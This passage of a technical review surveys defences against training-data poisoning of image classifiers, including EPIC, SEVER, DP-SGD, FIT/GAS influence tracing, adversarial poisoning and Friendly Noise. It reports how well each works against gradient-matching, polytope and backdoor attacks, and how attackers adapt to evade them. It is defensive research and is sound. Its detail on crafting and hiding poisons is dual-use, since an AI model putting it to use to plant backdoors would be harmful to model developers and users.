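The case for security rests on the effective poisons, which the researchers found by trying different combinations of the 500. Only about 8% were effective when the victim trained from scratch, compared with around 90% in transfer learning. Their explanation is that a small change to an image can rarely reproduce a gradient with millions of components, so only a few base examples can be turned into good matches. In transfer learning the gradient is much smaller and most base examples will do. (They attribute the difference between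 good and bad base examples to sharp regions of the loss.)

One proposed explanation is that, during training, the gradient of an effective poison moves from that of its base example towards that of the mislabelled target. Each poison's gradient starts from a different place, so it follows its own path, far from the gradients of other poisons and of its own class. In this account, the gradients of ineffective poisons move little and form larger clusters. Measurements partly support this explanation. After the first few epochs, the effective poisons' gradients had become more similar to the target's and very different from one another.

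However, gradients cannot all be close to the target's gradient and far from one another. If 40 gradients are mutually perpendicular, their average cosine with any fixed direction is at most 1/√40, or about 0.16. Even if each pair has a cosine of 0.1, the average cannot exceed 0.35. So either the effective poisons are isolated only while their gradients are moving towards the target's, which would be a good reason to filter early and often, or their individual gradients never closely match the target's.

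The second possibility fits the attack's objective better. Gradient matching aligns only the sum of the poisons' gradients, so many weak contributions can produce a strong total, and no poison has to match closely on its own. The attack could still depend on a small subset of the poisons, because it adds the gradients without rescaling them and a few large ones could dominate the sum.

Isolation in the full gradient space also doesn't guarantee isolation in the space where EPIC measures distances. Forty gradients can all be perpendicular to each other in a space with millions of dimensions, but not in one with nine. Effective poisons probably stand out in the nine-dimensional space because the network still makes unusual errors on them, whatever the directions of their full gradients.

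The effective subset is also unlikely to be the only one that works. If the attack needed every member of one particular group of 40 poisons, deleting half the data at random would almost always break it. Gradient matching still worked on ImageNet after such deletion, presumably because other combinations of poisons can work when some of the most effective ones are missing.

### Attack success with EPIC

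In its first tests, on 100 poisoned CIFAR-10 datasets with ε = 8, EPIC cut the success rate of gradient matching from 45% to 1% in 200-epoch runs. Test accuracy fell from 94.95% to 90.26%.

| Medoids, as a share of the data | Attack success, 40 epochs | Test accuracy | Attack success, 200 epochs | Test accuracy | Time for 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25% | 92.5% | 45% | 95.0% | 78 min |
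| 10% | 2.7% | 90.9% | 2.3% | 92.5% | 110 min |
| 20% | 1.3% | 89.0% | 1.0% | 89.7% | 95 min |
| 30% | 1.0% | 87.0% | 0.7% | 87.1% | 88 min |

The smallest setting gives most of the protection with about half the loss of accuracy. Larger settings take less time because they remove more images, so the rest of the training is shorter.

EPIC also remained effective with ε at 16. In 40-epoch runs on 20 datasets, its smallest setting reduced attack success from 90% to 10%, and its middle setting reduced it to zero. Against the Sleeper Agent backdoor, EPIC reduced success from 79% to 12%, but accuracy fell by six points. In transfer learning, it reduced the success of Bullseye Polytope from 86% to 1% with no loss of accuracy.

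### The images that EPIC removes

*SAGE* reports that when the victim trained from scratch, EPIC removed an average of 19,405 to 20,174 of the 50,000 images, depending on ε. Only 57 to 60 of the removed images were gradient-matching poisons. The earlier *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, by contrast, describes the number of clean images lost as small.

EPIC removed 39% of the images but far fewer poisons than chance would predict. Removing that many images at random would have removed about 195 of the 500 poisons. EPIC discarded clean images at more than three times the rate of poisons, so the poisons' share of the training data rose from 1% to more than 1.4%. Attack success still fell from at least 75% without a defence to between 5% and 10%.

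This result is consistent with the account of effective poisons. If ineffective poisons form large clusters, EPIC should keep them, and the 60 or so poisons it removed could include most of the 40 that mattered. The original paper's plots support this, since most effective poisons were alone in their clusters by epoch 10 and most of the others were by epoch 20. But *SAGE* did not identify the effective poisons, and the unexplained losses of accuracy in its from-scratch tests make the success rates hard to interpret. The stronger evidence that EPIC removes the right images is that attack success fell from 45% to 1% on 100 datasets, which random deletion would be unlikely to achieve.

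In transfer learning, EPIC worked much more like a conventional detector. It removed about 9,200 images, including 374 to 481 of the 500 poisons made by feature collision or Bullseye Polytope. Removing the same number of images at random would have caught about 92. Accuracy was the same as without the defence. The high detection rate makes sense if nearly all poisons are effective in that setting.

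Tests of EPIC on TinyImageNet gave conflicting results. In the original tests with Bullseye Polytope, EPIC lowered the attack success rate from 40% to zero on ten datasets. In *SAGE*'s tests on 20 datasets, the rate stayed at 30% even though EPIC removed two fifths of the data. The samples are so small that chance could explain the difference between the defended models.

### Rare images look like poisons

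Networks are slow to learn images from groups with few examples. Panaitescu-Liess, Kaya and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, tested how EPIC affects these groups in two datasets. Waterbirds shows water birds and land birds against backgrounds of water or land, and water birds on land are the rarest combination. CelebA contains photographs of faces labelled as blond or not blond, with blond men the rarest group.

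EPIC removed images from the rarest group at about the same rate as the poisons, eventually approaching 100% for both, and removed far fewer images from the common groups. In the gradient-matching test, this is partly due to the setup, because the researchers made the poisons from images of the rarest group. But they found the same pattern with two attacks that put false labels on images from common groups.

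Accuracy on the worst-classified group was between 3.2 and 14.3 points lower with ordinary EPIC than with a version prevented from removing any under-represented image. Overall accuracy hardly differed, so a defender who checks only that would miss the problem. The largest gap was on CelebA, where accuracy on the worst group was 40.5% with ordinary EPIC and 54.8% with the modified version. Each figure averages only three runs, and the smaller gaps on Waterbirds are within the variation between runs.

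Methods that try to help rare groups often give more weight in training to images that the network misclassifies, which can include poisons. In one test by Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, such a method gave extra weight to 99.9% of the poisons in a backdoor attack on CelebA. The backdoor's success rate was 97.7%, compared with 0.3% when the researchers kept the poisons out of the reweighted group. Difficulty alone is therefore a poor way to tell poisons from rare images, since removing difficult images harms rare groups and emphasising them helps the attacker.

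### Poisons with similar gradients

EPIC removes only medoids that are alone in their clusters, so poisons whose gradients cluster together would remain in the training data. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* acknowledges this and considers two ways an attacker might produce such clusters. The attacker could optimise the poisons to have similar gradients throughout training, but the paper predicts that this would take too much computation and weaken the attack. The attacker could also choose the base examples more carefully. The paper reports that picking images that look alike does not cluster the effective poisons' gradients, but it leaves open whether a better selection method would.

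No later paper seems to have tested either idea. The original experiments assume in principle that the attacker knows the defence, but the gradient-matching poisons in the main test came from public datasets made before EPIC existed. The 1% success rate therefore applies to attackers who did not expect EPIC. The earlier results on outlier detectors suggest that an extra constraint would make the attack less effective, but nobody has measured by how much in this case.

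### Filtering gradients that share a direction

SEVER, an older method, relies on almost the opposite assumption to EPIC, which removes examples whose gradients are isolated from the others. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Sever* that outliers can greatly change a model only if their gradients are large and consistently point in one direction. To remove such examples, the defender applies spectral signatures to each example's gradient at the final parameters instead of its features, then retrains the model, and repeats both steps for several rounds.

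SEVER's guarantee assumes that an attacker corrupts a share p of the data, that the clean gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction, and that the clean sample meets a further condition. With probability at least 0.9, SEVER then finds parameters at which the gradient of the true average loss has length at most a constant times σ√p, plus an allowance for imperfect training. The bound does not depend on the number of parameters, which is unusual for methods of this kind. If the loss is convex, the guarantee also implies that the model's average loss is close to the best possible.

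In experiments with linear models, SEVER did better than several simpler filters, including one that removed the examples whose gradients were farthest from the average. With 1% of a spam dataset corrupted, the worst attack left an error rate of 7.3% with SEVER and between 13.4% and 20.5% with the alternatives. Without corruption, the error rate was 3%. With 3% corrupted, six of 48 attacks did much more damage until the researchers added a third round of filtering. Some outliers had gradients of zero in the first round because they were classified correctly, so they stood out only after other outliers had been removed.

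These results are hard to apply to gradient matching. A deep network usually fits its poisons by the end of training, so their gradients at the final parameters may be nearly as short as those of clean images. The component that the poisons' gradients share may also be too small to detect. Suppose poisons make up a tenth of their class, and each has a gradient of length 1 with a cosine of 0.1 to the target's gradient. If the clean gradients average zero in the target gradient's direction, the poisons' shared component adds only 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.0009 to the variance in that direction. Ordinary differences between clean images could easily contribute more.

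SEVER was designed to defend against attacks that make a model worse overall. Its guarantee limits the gradient of the average loss, but a targeted attack leaves that loss almost unchanged, so the guarantee would not protect the target even if it held fully.

### Limiting every gradient

In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) observed that poisons in several older attacks produced larger gradients than clean examples, often pointing in a different direction. Their defence, gradient shaping, aims to reduce both differences and treats all examples alike, so it doesn't need to identify the poisons.

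They implemented it with differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, a training method designed to stop a model from revealing its training data. Differential privacy limits how much any single example can change the result of training. At each step, the defender shortens every per-example gradient longer than a chosen limit M to length M, adds random Gaussian noise, and updates the model with the result. For a batch of B images with gradients gᵢ, the update uses

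(1/B) × (Σ gᵢ min(1, M/‖gᵢ‖) + noise).

This worked well against a single feature-collision poison added while a trained model was being updated. A small M alone reduced the attack's success rate from 47% to 9% on records of customer purchases, and to about 1% on images of clothing. On CIFAR-10, success fell from 50% to 21%, but the model lost 15% of its accuracy even with the better of two settings. In one of the purchase experiments, the poison's gradient was on average more than seven times as long as a clean one, and DP-SGD made their lengths almost equal.

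Limiting the length of each gradient was not enough to stop attacks that used several poisons, because the sum of several short gradients could still be long. As Hong and colleagues reduced the limit M from 8 to 0.1, the average number of poisons needed for a successful attack on the purchase data rose from 1.1 to 5.4, but at least 94% of attacks still succeeded. Adding enough noise cut the success rate to 7% for one model, which lost 75% of its accuracy, and to zero for another, which lost 61%.

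Gradient matching is an extreme case of the same problem, since it spreads the attack over hundreds of poisons. If clean images have gradients at least as long as the poisons' gradients, a length limit affects both groups equally. The noise averages zero, so it tends to cancel out over many steps, while the poisons keep pushing the model in the same direction. Noise strong enough to drown out this push would also obscure much of what the model learns from clean images. Hong and colleagues point out that DP-SGD is also inefficient because it keeps adding the same amount of noise even as gradients shrink during training. They suggest adjusting the noise to the average gradient length in the previous epoch, but did not test this.

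### The price in accuracy

In their original experiments on CIFAR-10, with ε at 16, Geiping and colleagues found that DP-SGD reduced the success rate of gradient matching below 15% only when it also lowered validation accuracy by more than 20 points. On the 100 datasets used to test EPIC, with ε at 8, DP-SGD reduced success to 2% in both 40-epoch and 200-epoch runs, but accuracy fell from 92.5% to 70.3% in the shorter runs and from 95.0% to 80.7% in the longer ones. EPIC with the fewest medoids gave almost the same protection in the longer runs, with 92.5% accuracy.

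DP-SGD gave even less protection in transfer learning. When Geiping and colleagues tested it against Bullseye Polytope in 2021, the attack succeeded every time at two low noise levels. A higher level lowered accuracy from 92% to 70%, and the attack still succeeded 85% of the time. A defender who retrains only the last layer can do little to counter poisons whose features already resemble the target's.

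DP-SGD made one backdoor more effective. The attack used a small Firefox logo as the trigger and poisoned 5% of the data. Under DP-SGD, its success rate rose from 80% to 94%, while accuracy fell by 22 points. This may be because a simple pattern repeated in thousands of images survives the noise DP-SGD adds better than the subtler features that distinguish the classes.

### Attackers who expect the noise

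Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, criticise researchers for assuming that attackers will not adapt to a defence. Attackers can adapt to DP-SGD, even though it does not depend on any particular mark left by the poisons. They can apply the same limits and noise to the gradients while making the poisons, much as gradient matching already allows for random crops and flips. Geiping and colleagues make the same point, and write that gradient matching has already been adapted to differentially private training.

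*HaS-Nets* (2020) tested gradient shaping against backdoor attacks on images of clothing, with 600 poisons, a gradient length limit of 4 and light noise. Conventional backdoors succeeded 10% to 20% of the time, while one with modified labels succeeded 63% of the time. However, the conventional version did better against a convolutional network. An attacker limited to clean labels could not use this modification.

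*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) assumes an attacker who can alter the code that computes the loss. Gradient shaping that stopped an ordinary attack with 1% of the data poisoned had almost no effect on an attack through the loss code, which reached 99% success without reducing the model's accuracy on its main task. The attacker's code changed the gradient of every batch, so the harmful contributions were no longer rare. Someone who can only alter training images has much less power, but the result shows that gradient shaping depends heavily on clean examples outnumbering poisoned ones.

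## Tracing poisons back from the target

EPIC and gradient shaping don't require the defender to know which image the attacker is targeting. A defender who has that image can rank the training images by how much each one pushed the model towards misclassifying it. Gradient-matching poisons should be near the top of the list, even though each may look ordinary beside the other images of its class, because the attack succeeds only if together they outweigh the clean data's effect on the target.

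Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) built a defence on this asymmetry in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*. They also used it to find the target, since a test image with an unusual number of highly influential training examples is likely to be the target.

### Influence along the training run

A training example's influence on a prediction is how much the prediction would change if the model were trained without that example. Measuring this directly requires retraining the model once for every example, so researchers estimate it from gradients.

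Let gᵢ be the gradient of training image i under its own label, and g_t the gradient of the test image under the label that the finished model gives it. If an attack has succeeded, that label is the adversarial one, and g_t is the gradient that gradient matching imitates. A training step of size α on image i alone moves the parameters by −αgᵢ, which lowers the loss on the test image by about α gᵢ · g_t. An estimator called TracInCP adds up these reductions over saved copies of the network, known as checkpoints:

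influence of i = Σ (α/B) gᵢ · g_t, summed over the checkpoints,

where B is the batch size and both gradients are recomputed at each checkpoint. A positive value means that image i pushed the model towards its final answer.

At each checkpoint, the total influence of the poisons is the dot product of g_t with their total gradient. Gradient matching tries to align these two vectors, so an attacker cannot remove the total influence without giving up the attack. But the attacker has some freedom in how to divide that influence among the poisons.

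### Why confident images get too little credit

When a network has fitted an image well, its gradient for that image is small, so TracInCP assigns the image little influence. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty. They prove that, for models with a single output and common losses such as the logistic loss, whichever of two examples has the lower loss always has the smaller gradient at the output.

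Poisons can be among the best-fitted examples because they reinforce one another. Once 150 similar images have together caused a network to learn a pattern, the network has little loss on any one of them.

Hammoudeh and Lowd gave four standard influence estimators a deliberately easy test. They trained networks to tell frogs from aeroplanes, using 10,000 CIFAR-10 images plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled as aeroplanes. The networks always classified new zeros as aeroplanes when trained with the 150 zeros, but answered close to randomly when trained without them. The 150 zeros were clearly responsible, yet none of the estimators consistently ranked them among the five most influential images. The zeros' median loss was often several orders of magnitude below that of the clean images.

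The correction, called renormalisation, divides every gradient by its length. Applied to TracInCP, it gives gradient aggregated similarity, or GAS:

GAS of i = Σ (α/B) (gᵢ · g_t) / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖g_t‖), summed over the checkpoints.

GAS is a weighted sum of cosines, so an image can score highly if its gradient points the right way, however short that gradient is. With renormalisation, the top five images were consistently zeros. Because it ignores the length of each image's gradient, GAS no longer estimates the effect of removing a single image. It is better understood as a way to find members of an influential group.

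### From influence to a target, and back to the poisons

The full procedure, called FIT, starts with a set of test images that might be targets. The defender

1. computes the GAS of every training image on each candidate;
2. converts each score v to an anomaly score, (v − median)/Q, where Q measures the typical spread of the scores;
3. ranks the candidates by their tenth-largest anomaly score, or their second-largest in the image-poisoning test;
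4. takes the top candidate as the likely target and removes every training image whose anomaly score exceeds a cutoff;
5. retrains the model, and repeats the scoring and removal with a gradually lower cutoff until the candidate's predicted label changes.

For an ordinary test image, the scores roughly follow a normal distribution. For a target, the poisons form a separate bump at the upper end, which makes the tail heavy. Hammoudeh and Lowd use the median and Q because a few extreme scores from poisons barely affect them but would distort a mean and standard deviation. The comparison usually works better when it uses only training images that carry the candidate's predicted label.

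They tested four attacks: a backdoor using a burst of noise in speech recordings, a backdoor using a small pattern in images, a text attack on a film-review classifier, and the convex polytope attack on a fine-tuned image network. The table shows the results of removal with GAS when the defender already knew a target.

| Attack | Poisons | Clean examples | Success without defence | Poisons removed | Clean examples removed | Change in accuracy |
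|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 21–28 | 3,000 | 99.8% | 98.4% | 0.07% | 0.0 points |
| Image backdoor | 150 | 9,850 | 90.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% | −0.1 points |
| Text poisoning | 50 | 67,349 | 97.9% | 99.6% | 0.02% | +0.2 points |
| Convex polytope | 50 | 24,950 | 77.9% | 65.1% | 0.02% | 0.0 points |

The procedure continues until the target's label changes, so attack success on the known target fell to zero in every case. The small loss of clean data is better evidence that the method works. Against the convex polytope attack, the defender removed about 33 poisons and five clean images. In the backdoor tests, removal based on one target also protected most of the others, lowering attack success across all targets from 100% to 4.7% for speech and from 90.5% to 11.9% for images.

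Target identification was nearly perfect for the backdoors and the text attack. For the convex polytope attack, with one target among 451 candidates, FIT with GAS scored above 0.8 on average, where each trial's score is 1 divided by the target's rank. Hammoudeh and Lowd infer an average rank better than 1.25, but this doesn't follow from an average of reciprocals. If the target came first in 80% of trials and 400th in the rest, the score would also be about 0.8, but the average rank would be about 81. The target's rank also depends on the number of candidates. If one of 450 harmless images outranks the target, about 11 would do so in a test set of 5,000.

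### Attackers who try to hide their influence

Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested an attacker who knew about the defence. They added an estimate of the poisons' GAS to the convex polytope objective to reduce their influence while keeping the target surrounded. The extra term took so much memory that they had to use fewer poisons and fewer stand-in networks, which by itself lowered attack success from 77.9% to 64.3%. The adaptive attack's success rate averaged 63.1% over four pairs of classes.

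It made detection only slightly harder. The area under the precision–recall curve for separating poisons from clean images with GAS, which is 1 when every poison outranks every clean image, fell from 0.73 to 0.68. The score for finding the target fell from 0.86 to 0.78. Removal still changed the target's label, but in three of the four class pairs it took out only 18% to 36% of the poisons.

This is more adaptive testing than most of the filters have had, but it covers one attack with limited memory, and none of the four attacks was gradient matching. Hammoudeh and Lowd argue that poisons must align with the target at some point in training. For gradient matching, this is certain only for the sum of the poisons' gradients.

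Suppose each poison's gradient has a cosine of 0.1 with g_t, and the cosines of clean images in the same class are normally distributed around zero. If the clean cosines have a standard deviation of 0.02, the poisons are five standard deviations above the mean and are easy to find. If the standard deviation is 0.1, about 700 of the 4,500 clean images score at least as high as a typical poison. We would need to measure real data to know which case is closer. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* estimates that about 40 of 500 poisons are effective. This gives some reason for optimism, because those 40 may be more strongly aligned with g_t and FIT needs only about ten high scores to detect a target.

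Hammoudeh and Lowd warn that poisons may also be too common to count as outliers if they make up around 10% of the data. A 1% budget on CIFAR-10 alters 10% of the poisoned class. However, GAS separated the poisons well when Hammoudeh and Lowd poisoned 10% of a training set with a weakened image backdoor.

A more basic difficulty is that the defender must know the target, or have a set of candidates that includes it. This is easy after a known failure. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) describes an earlier forensic method that starts from a malicious output, groups the training data by estimated influence and rules out the groups unconnected to that output. Before any failure, the target could be any input the model might receive.

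### Which inputs are easy to poison

Xu and colleagues rank possible targets before any attack takes place. They ran 900 gradient-matching attacks on aeroplanes, pairing each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images with each of the nine possible adversarial labels. They tested each attack on eight newly trained victim models. The average success rate was 78.94%, with 58.67% of attacks succeeding against all eight models and 17.44% against three or fewer.

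Their first measure, ergodic prediction accuracy, records how consistently clean networks classify an image during training. With M networks trained for N epochs each, it is

EPA = (number of correct predictions for the image) / (M × N),

counting one prediction per network at the end of each epoch. On CIFAR-10 they used 100 networks and 40 epochs. Among the 50 aeroplanes with the highest EPA, attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time, compared with 93.83% among the 50 with the lowest.

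Some of those successes needed no attack, because a clean model already gave the image the adversarial label. This happened in 1,135 of the 9,000 image-and-label pairs across all ten classes. Even if all of them involved low-EPA images, excluding them would lower a 94% success rate only to about 92%, so these cases do not explain the contrast.

The network's final confidence is a poor substitute for EPA. In one test, the network finished training with average confidence above 99.8% on each of two groups of aeroplanes, but the groups' average EPAs were 0.996 and 0.925. Attacks succeeded against 47% of the first group and 91% of the second.

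EPA predicts how easily an image can be poisoned much better at the extremes than for typical images. For 200 randomly chosen aeroplanes, its correlation with gradient matching's success was only −0.14, so it accounted for about 2% of the variation. On TinyImageNet it failed altogether, and in one test the low-EPA images were harder to poison than the high-EPA ones. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, since each class has only 500 training images.

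EPA also requires the image's true label. A substitute, the dominant prediction score, uses the share of predictions that went to the most common label. That label was correct for 99.6% of images in the highest-scoring fifth. The reported counts imply that it was correct for only 46% in the lowest-scoring fifth, where many of the vulnerable images should be.

Neither score depends on the adversarial label, although the same image can be much easier to push towards one class than another. The poisoning distance addresses this. Starting from a clean model with parameters θ, it is the smallest step that produces the adversarial label a:

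δ = the smallest η > 0 for which the model with parameters θ − ηg_t classifies the target as a.

Here g_t is again the gradient that gradient matching imitates, and δ is the step size the model would need in the attacker's preferred direction. The distance moved is δ‖g_t‖. A binary search finds δ for all nine wrong labels in 1.3 seconds per image and model. Xu and colleagues compared the easiest and hardest adversarial labels for each class and found that δ was smaller for the easier label in eight of the ten classes, but the differences were small compared with the variation between images.

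The budget lower bound, τ, estimates how many poisons an attacker would need. Let θ_p be the parameters after the step just described. For training to settle there, the poisons' gradients must cancel those of the clean data, the same condition that Koh and colleagues used in their attack on linear classifiers. In a linear classifier with c classes, the dot product of θ_p with one image's gradient cannot be lower than −W((c − 1)/e), whatever the image contains. W is Lambert's function, the solution w of weʷ = x, and for ten classes the limit is about −1.1. If ḡ is the average clean gradient at θ_p, the ratio of poisons to clean images must therefore be at least

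τ = max(0, θ_p · ḡ / W((c − 1)/e)).

(The published formula has c − 1/e instead of (c − 1)/e.) The formula gives a minimum only for reaching θ_p. Other parameters may also misclassify the target and need fewer poisons, so a high τ doesn't prove that an image is safe. Xu and colleagues report averages between 0.04% and 0.34%, well below the usual 1% budget. Like δ, τ was lower for the easier label in eight of ten classes.

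### Scores that change from run to run

In 41% of the 900 aeroplane attacks, at least one of the eight victims resisted, although all eight had the same type of network and the same target. Influence estimates also vary between runs. In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits, then changed only the order of two training images. The influence score of one of those images fell from high to much lower.

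GAS avoids some of this variation because it scores every image at every checkpoint, whether or not the image was in a recent batch, but the checkpoints still come from one run. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes averaging scores over several independent runs as common practice, and distinguishes noise in the scores from noise in the outcome of training. Averaging over E runs divides the variance of the score noise by E, but it doesn't make the outcome of the next training run more predictable.

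This affects when FIT stops removing images. If an attack works in half of all training runs, one retrained model has a 50% chance of classifying the target correctly even if the defender has removed nothing. Requiring five correct models in a row would reduce that chance to about 3%.

An average can also hide the relevant effect. Panda and colleagues compare two training examples with the same average effect. Removing one always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing the other raises it by 1 point in only a tenth of runs. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) similarly found a training point whose removal barely moved the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between runs. For a targeted attack, the relevant quantity is the share of runs that give the adversarial label.

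Panda and colleagues therefore define influence through a statistical test. Imagine many training runs with a group of examples and many without it. Someone sees a measurement from one run, such as the loss on a test image, and guesses whether that run included the group. Let α be the share of runs with the group that they guess wrongly and β the share of runs without it. The influence is

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β),

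where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. If the guesses are no better than chance, μ is 0. If both error rates are 16%, μ is about 2.

The f-INE algorithm estimates this from one main training run and an auxiliary network. After each epoch, it compares the test image's gradient with the gradients of two random batches, one that includes the group and one that excludes it. It subtracts the auxiliary network's values to remove shared trends, treats the results from different epochs as samples, and takes the largest μ over all thresholds. This saves a lot of computation, but variation between epochs of one run is only a proxy for variation between runs, and taking the largest μ gives weight to tails that contain few samples.

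On mislabelled digits, f-INE was only 0.05% better than TracIn, the estimator TracInCP is based on. It did better on poisoned instructions for a language model, where its scores also varied 64% less across three runs than those of a method that averages gradient cosines. Panda and colleagues did not test it on optimised clean-label images, where a hidden group of poisons that each contribute weakly would be harder to find.

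More stable scores can still measure the wrong quantity. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looked for wrong labels in CIFAR-10 and varied only the model output on which it measured influence. Using the correct class's score instead of the loss raised TracIn's area under the precision–recall curve from 0.35 to 0.60, but lowered another estimator's from 0.54 to 0.42. A low influence score is therefore weak evidence that an image is clean.

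### A proposal for choosing candidates

A defender could use vulnerability scores to choose candidates and then run FIT on those. Neither Hammoudeh and Lowd nor Xu and colleagues tested this combination.

The aeroplane results suggest that vulnerability alone is a poor way to shortlist likely targets. If attackers choose targets at random and succeed 79% of the time, the most vulnerable tenth of images can account for at most 10% × 100/79, or about 13%, of successful attacks. Because the attack works on most images, knowing the easiest ones hardly narrows the search. Attackers also choose targets for their value, and a valuable target, such as the bag in the luggage example, might be difficult to attack.

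Defenders would do better to start with the inputs whose misclassification would do the most harm, then use δ or the dominant prediction score to decide which of those to examine first. The ranking would help more if attackers prefer easy targets or have small budgets. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, attacks on dog images succeeded 66% of the time for low-EPA images and 26% for high-EPA ones.

A defender who knows the candidates' true labels can shortlist them more simply by examining only the model's errors, because the target of a successful attack is always misclassified. Vulnerability scores are more useful for inputs without labels, but Xu and colleagues compute them from clean models. A defender with only suspect data would have to compute them from a model that may already be poisoned, and how that would affect the ranking is unknown.

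The computation FIT needs grows with the number of training images, candidates, checkpoints and model parameters, and with the number of runs if the defender averages scores across them. In the convex polytope test, with about 150 checkpoints and 25,000 training images, Hammoudeh and Lowd needed about 35 minutes per candidate on one old GPU, a Tesla K80, when they processed 135 candidates together. At that rate, checking 100 candidates against the full CIFAR-10 training set would take about five days, and checking all 10,000 test images would take about 16 months. Newer hardware would shorten both times.

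Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest ranking all candidates at a single checkpoint, then running the full calculation on the top tenth. They saw no meaningful loss from this in the text attack. It may be riskier for images, because the final checkpoint alone separated convex polytope poisons less well, scoring 0.60 to 0.84 compared with 0.89 to 0.96 for the full set of checkpoints. The removal stage also requires retraining several models per round, but only for the few candidates that look like targets.

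## Training that disrupts poisons without finding them

FIT needs a list of possible targets, and the filters need some property that distinguishes poisons from clean images. A defender can instead keep every image and change how the model trains on them. The poisons rely on exact pixel values and on the attacker's guess about the victim's training, so changing the pixels or the training may stop them from working, even if the defender doesn't know which images are poisoned.

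Such protection may not last. Random crops and flips stopped most gradient-matching attacks until the attacker accounted for them. Geiping and colleagues point out that most changes to a training procedure, even a new learning rate, weaken an attacker who doesn't expect them. Such defences therefore have to be tested against attackers who know about them.

### Training on the defender's own poisons

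Adversarial training is an older defence against altered test images. At each step, the defender finds small changes to the training images that raise the model's loss, then trains the model to classify the changed images correctly. In 2021, Geiping and colleagues adapted this to poisoning, in a method known as adversarial poisoning. The defender doesn't know the real target, so each batch gets its own stand-in targets. For every batch, the defender

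1. assigns each image at random to a poison group, with probability s, or to a group of stand-in targets;
2. takes the most common label in the poison group as the adversarial label;
3. alters the poison group with five steps of gradient matching, within the bound ε, so that its gradient would teach the current model to give the stand-in targets that label;
4. trains the model on both groups together, with their original labels.

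Each batch thus trains the model on both the poisons and the correctly labelled images they were meant to disrupt. Five steps can produce useful poisons because the defender has the model's exact parameters, whereas a real attacker has to guess them and runs about 250 steps. Choosing the adversarial labels at random would work less well, because the stand-in targets' gradients would largely cancel out.

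A larger s alters more of each batch. Liu and colleagues tested how this affects gradient matching when training from scratch, and Geiping and colleagues tested how it affects Bullseye Polytope in transfer learning. The table shows both sets of results. Both tests used 20 trials per setting, a 1% budget and ε of 16. They ran on different hardware, so times are comparable only within each test.

| s | Gradient matching, success | Accuracy | Time | Bullseye Polytope, success | Accuracy | Time |
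|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75% | 93.5% | – | 100% | 92.0% | 8 min |
| 0.25 | 15% | 93.3% | 2 h 39 min | 90% | 91.2% | 31 min |
| 0.5 | 10% | 92.8% | 3 h 41 min | 70% | 89.8% | 35 min |
| 0.75 | 0% | 91.3% | 4 h 30 min | 10% | 88.6% | 40 min |

When a model is trained from scratch, even the weakest setting stops most attacks and barely reduces accuracy. In transfer learning, only the strongest setting helps much, because the defender controls just the last layer.

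In their own test of training from scratch, with s at 0.75, Geiping and colleagues lowered the success rate of gradient matching from 90% to zero. Accuracy fell from 92.0% to 88.3%, and training time rose from 16 minutes to 4 hours 14 minutes. With the defence, the attack failed in all 20 trials, which is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 17%.

Where the attack allowed it, the attackers in these tests knew about the defence. They trained their own network with the same defence and settings and made the poisons on it. Geiping and colleagues also tried simulating the in-batch poisoning while making the poisons, but this made the optimisation too difficult and weakened the attack.

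Practising against gradient matching also protected the model from other attacks. MetaPoison's success rate fell from 70% to 10%, and a hidden-trigger backdoor's fell from 56% to 3%. In transfer learning, Bullseye Polytope's success rate was 0% after practice against gradient matching, compared with 10% after practice against Bullseye Polytope itself.

Plots of the features suggest that the defence works by making the model treat Bullseye Polytope poisons near the target much like mislabelled images. The defended model gave these poisons the target's true class, despite their different training labels, and did not pull the target into the poisons' labelled class.

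The protection depends on how closely the practice attacks resemble the real one. Geiping and colleagues showed this with visible 4-by-4-pixel triggers on 5% of the training images. Practising with patches of random noise lowered the success rate of a noise trigger from 70% to 30%, but lowered the success rate of a small Firefox logo only from 80% to 66%. Practising with patches cut from other photographs lowered both to about 26%.

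### Noise that leaves the predictions alone

Adversarial poisoning needs a fresh attack for every batch. The Friendly Noise defence of Liu and colleagues computes one perturbation per image early in training and reuses it. The idea is to change each image as much as possible without changing what the model predicts. Useful features should survive, while a poison's finely tuned perturbation may not. (They explain the effect by the shape of the loss around the poisons.)

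Let f(x) be the model's predicted probabilities for image x. The friendly noise n for that image minimises

KL( f(x + n) ‖ f(x) ) − λ‖n‖₂,

with no pixel changed by more than a bound ζ. The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, which is zero when they are the same. The second term rewards larger noise, and λ sets the balance. The result puts the maximum change on some pixels and leaves others almost untouched.

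The defender computes this noise after five epochs, because the model's predictions mean little before then, and much later the poisons may already have affected the model. From then on, the defender adds to every image its friendly noise plus new random noise at each epoch. In the main tests, each kind of noise could change a pixel by up to 16, so together they could change it by up to 32, twice the attacker's bound.

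Friendly noise combined with random noise of plus or minus 16 per pixel reduced the success of gradient matching from 75% to 0% on 20 datasets. Accuracy fell from 93.5% to 91.5%, and training took 37 minutes, about a seventh of the time the strongest adversarial poisoning took on the same hardware. Liu and colleagues also computed friendly noise on LeNet, a much smaller network, and it protected a ResNet-18 equally well.

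To see how much of this is due to the friendly noise, Liu and colleagues tested each component alone, at twice the strength to keep the total noise comparable.

| Type of random noise | Random noise alone: success | Accuracy | With friendly noise: success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0% | 89.5% | 0% | 91.5% |
| Plus or minus a fixed value | 5% | 89.3% | 0% | 91.5% |
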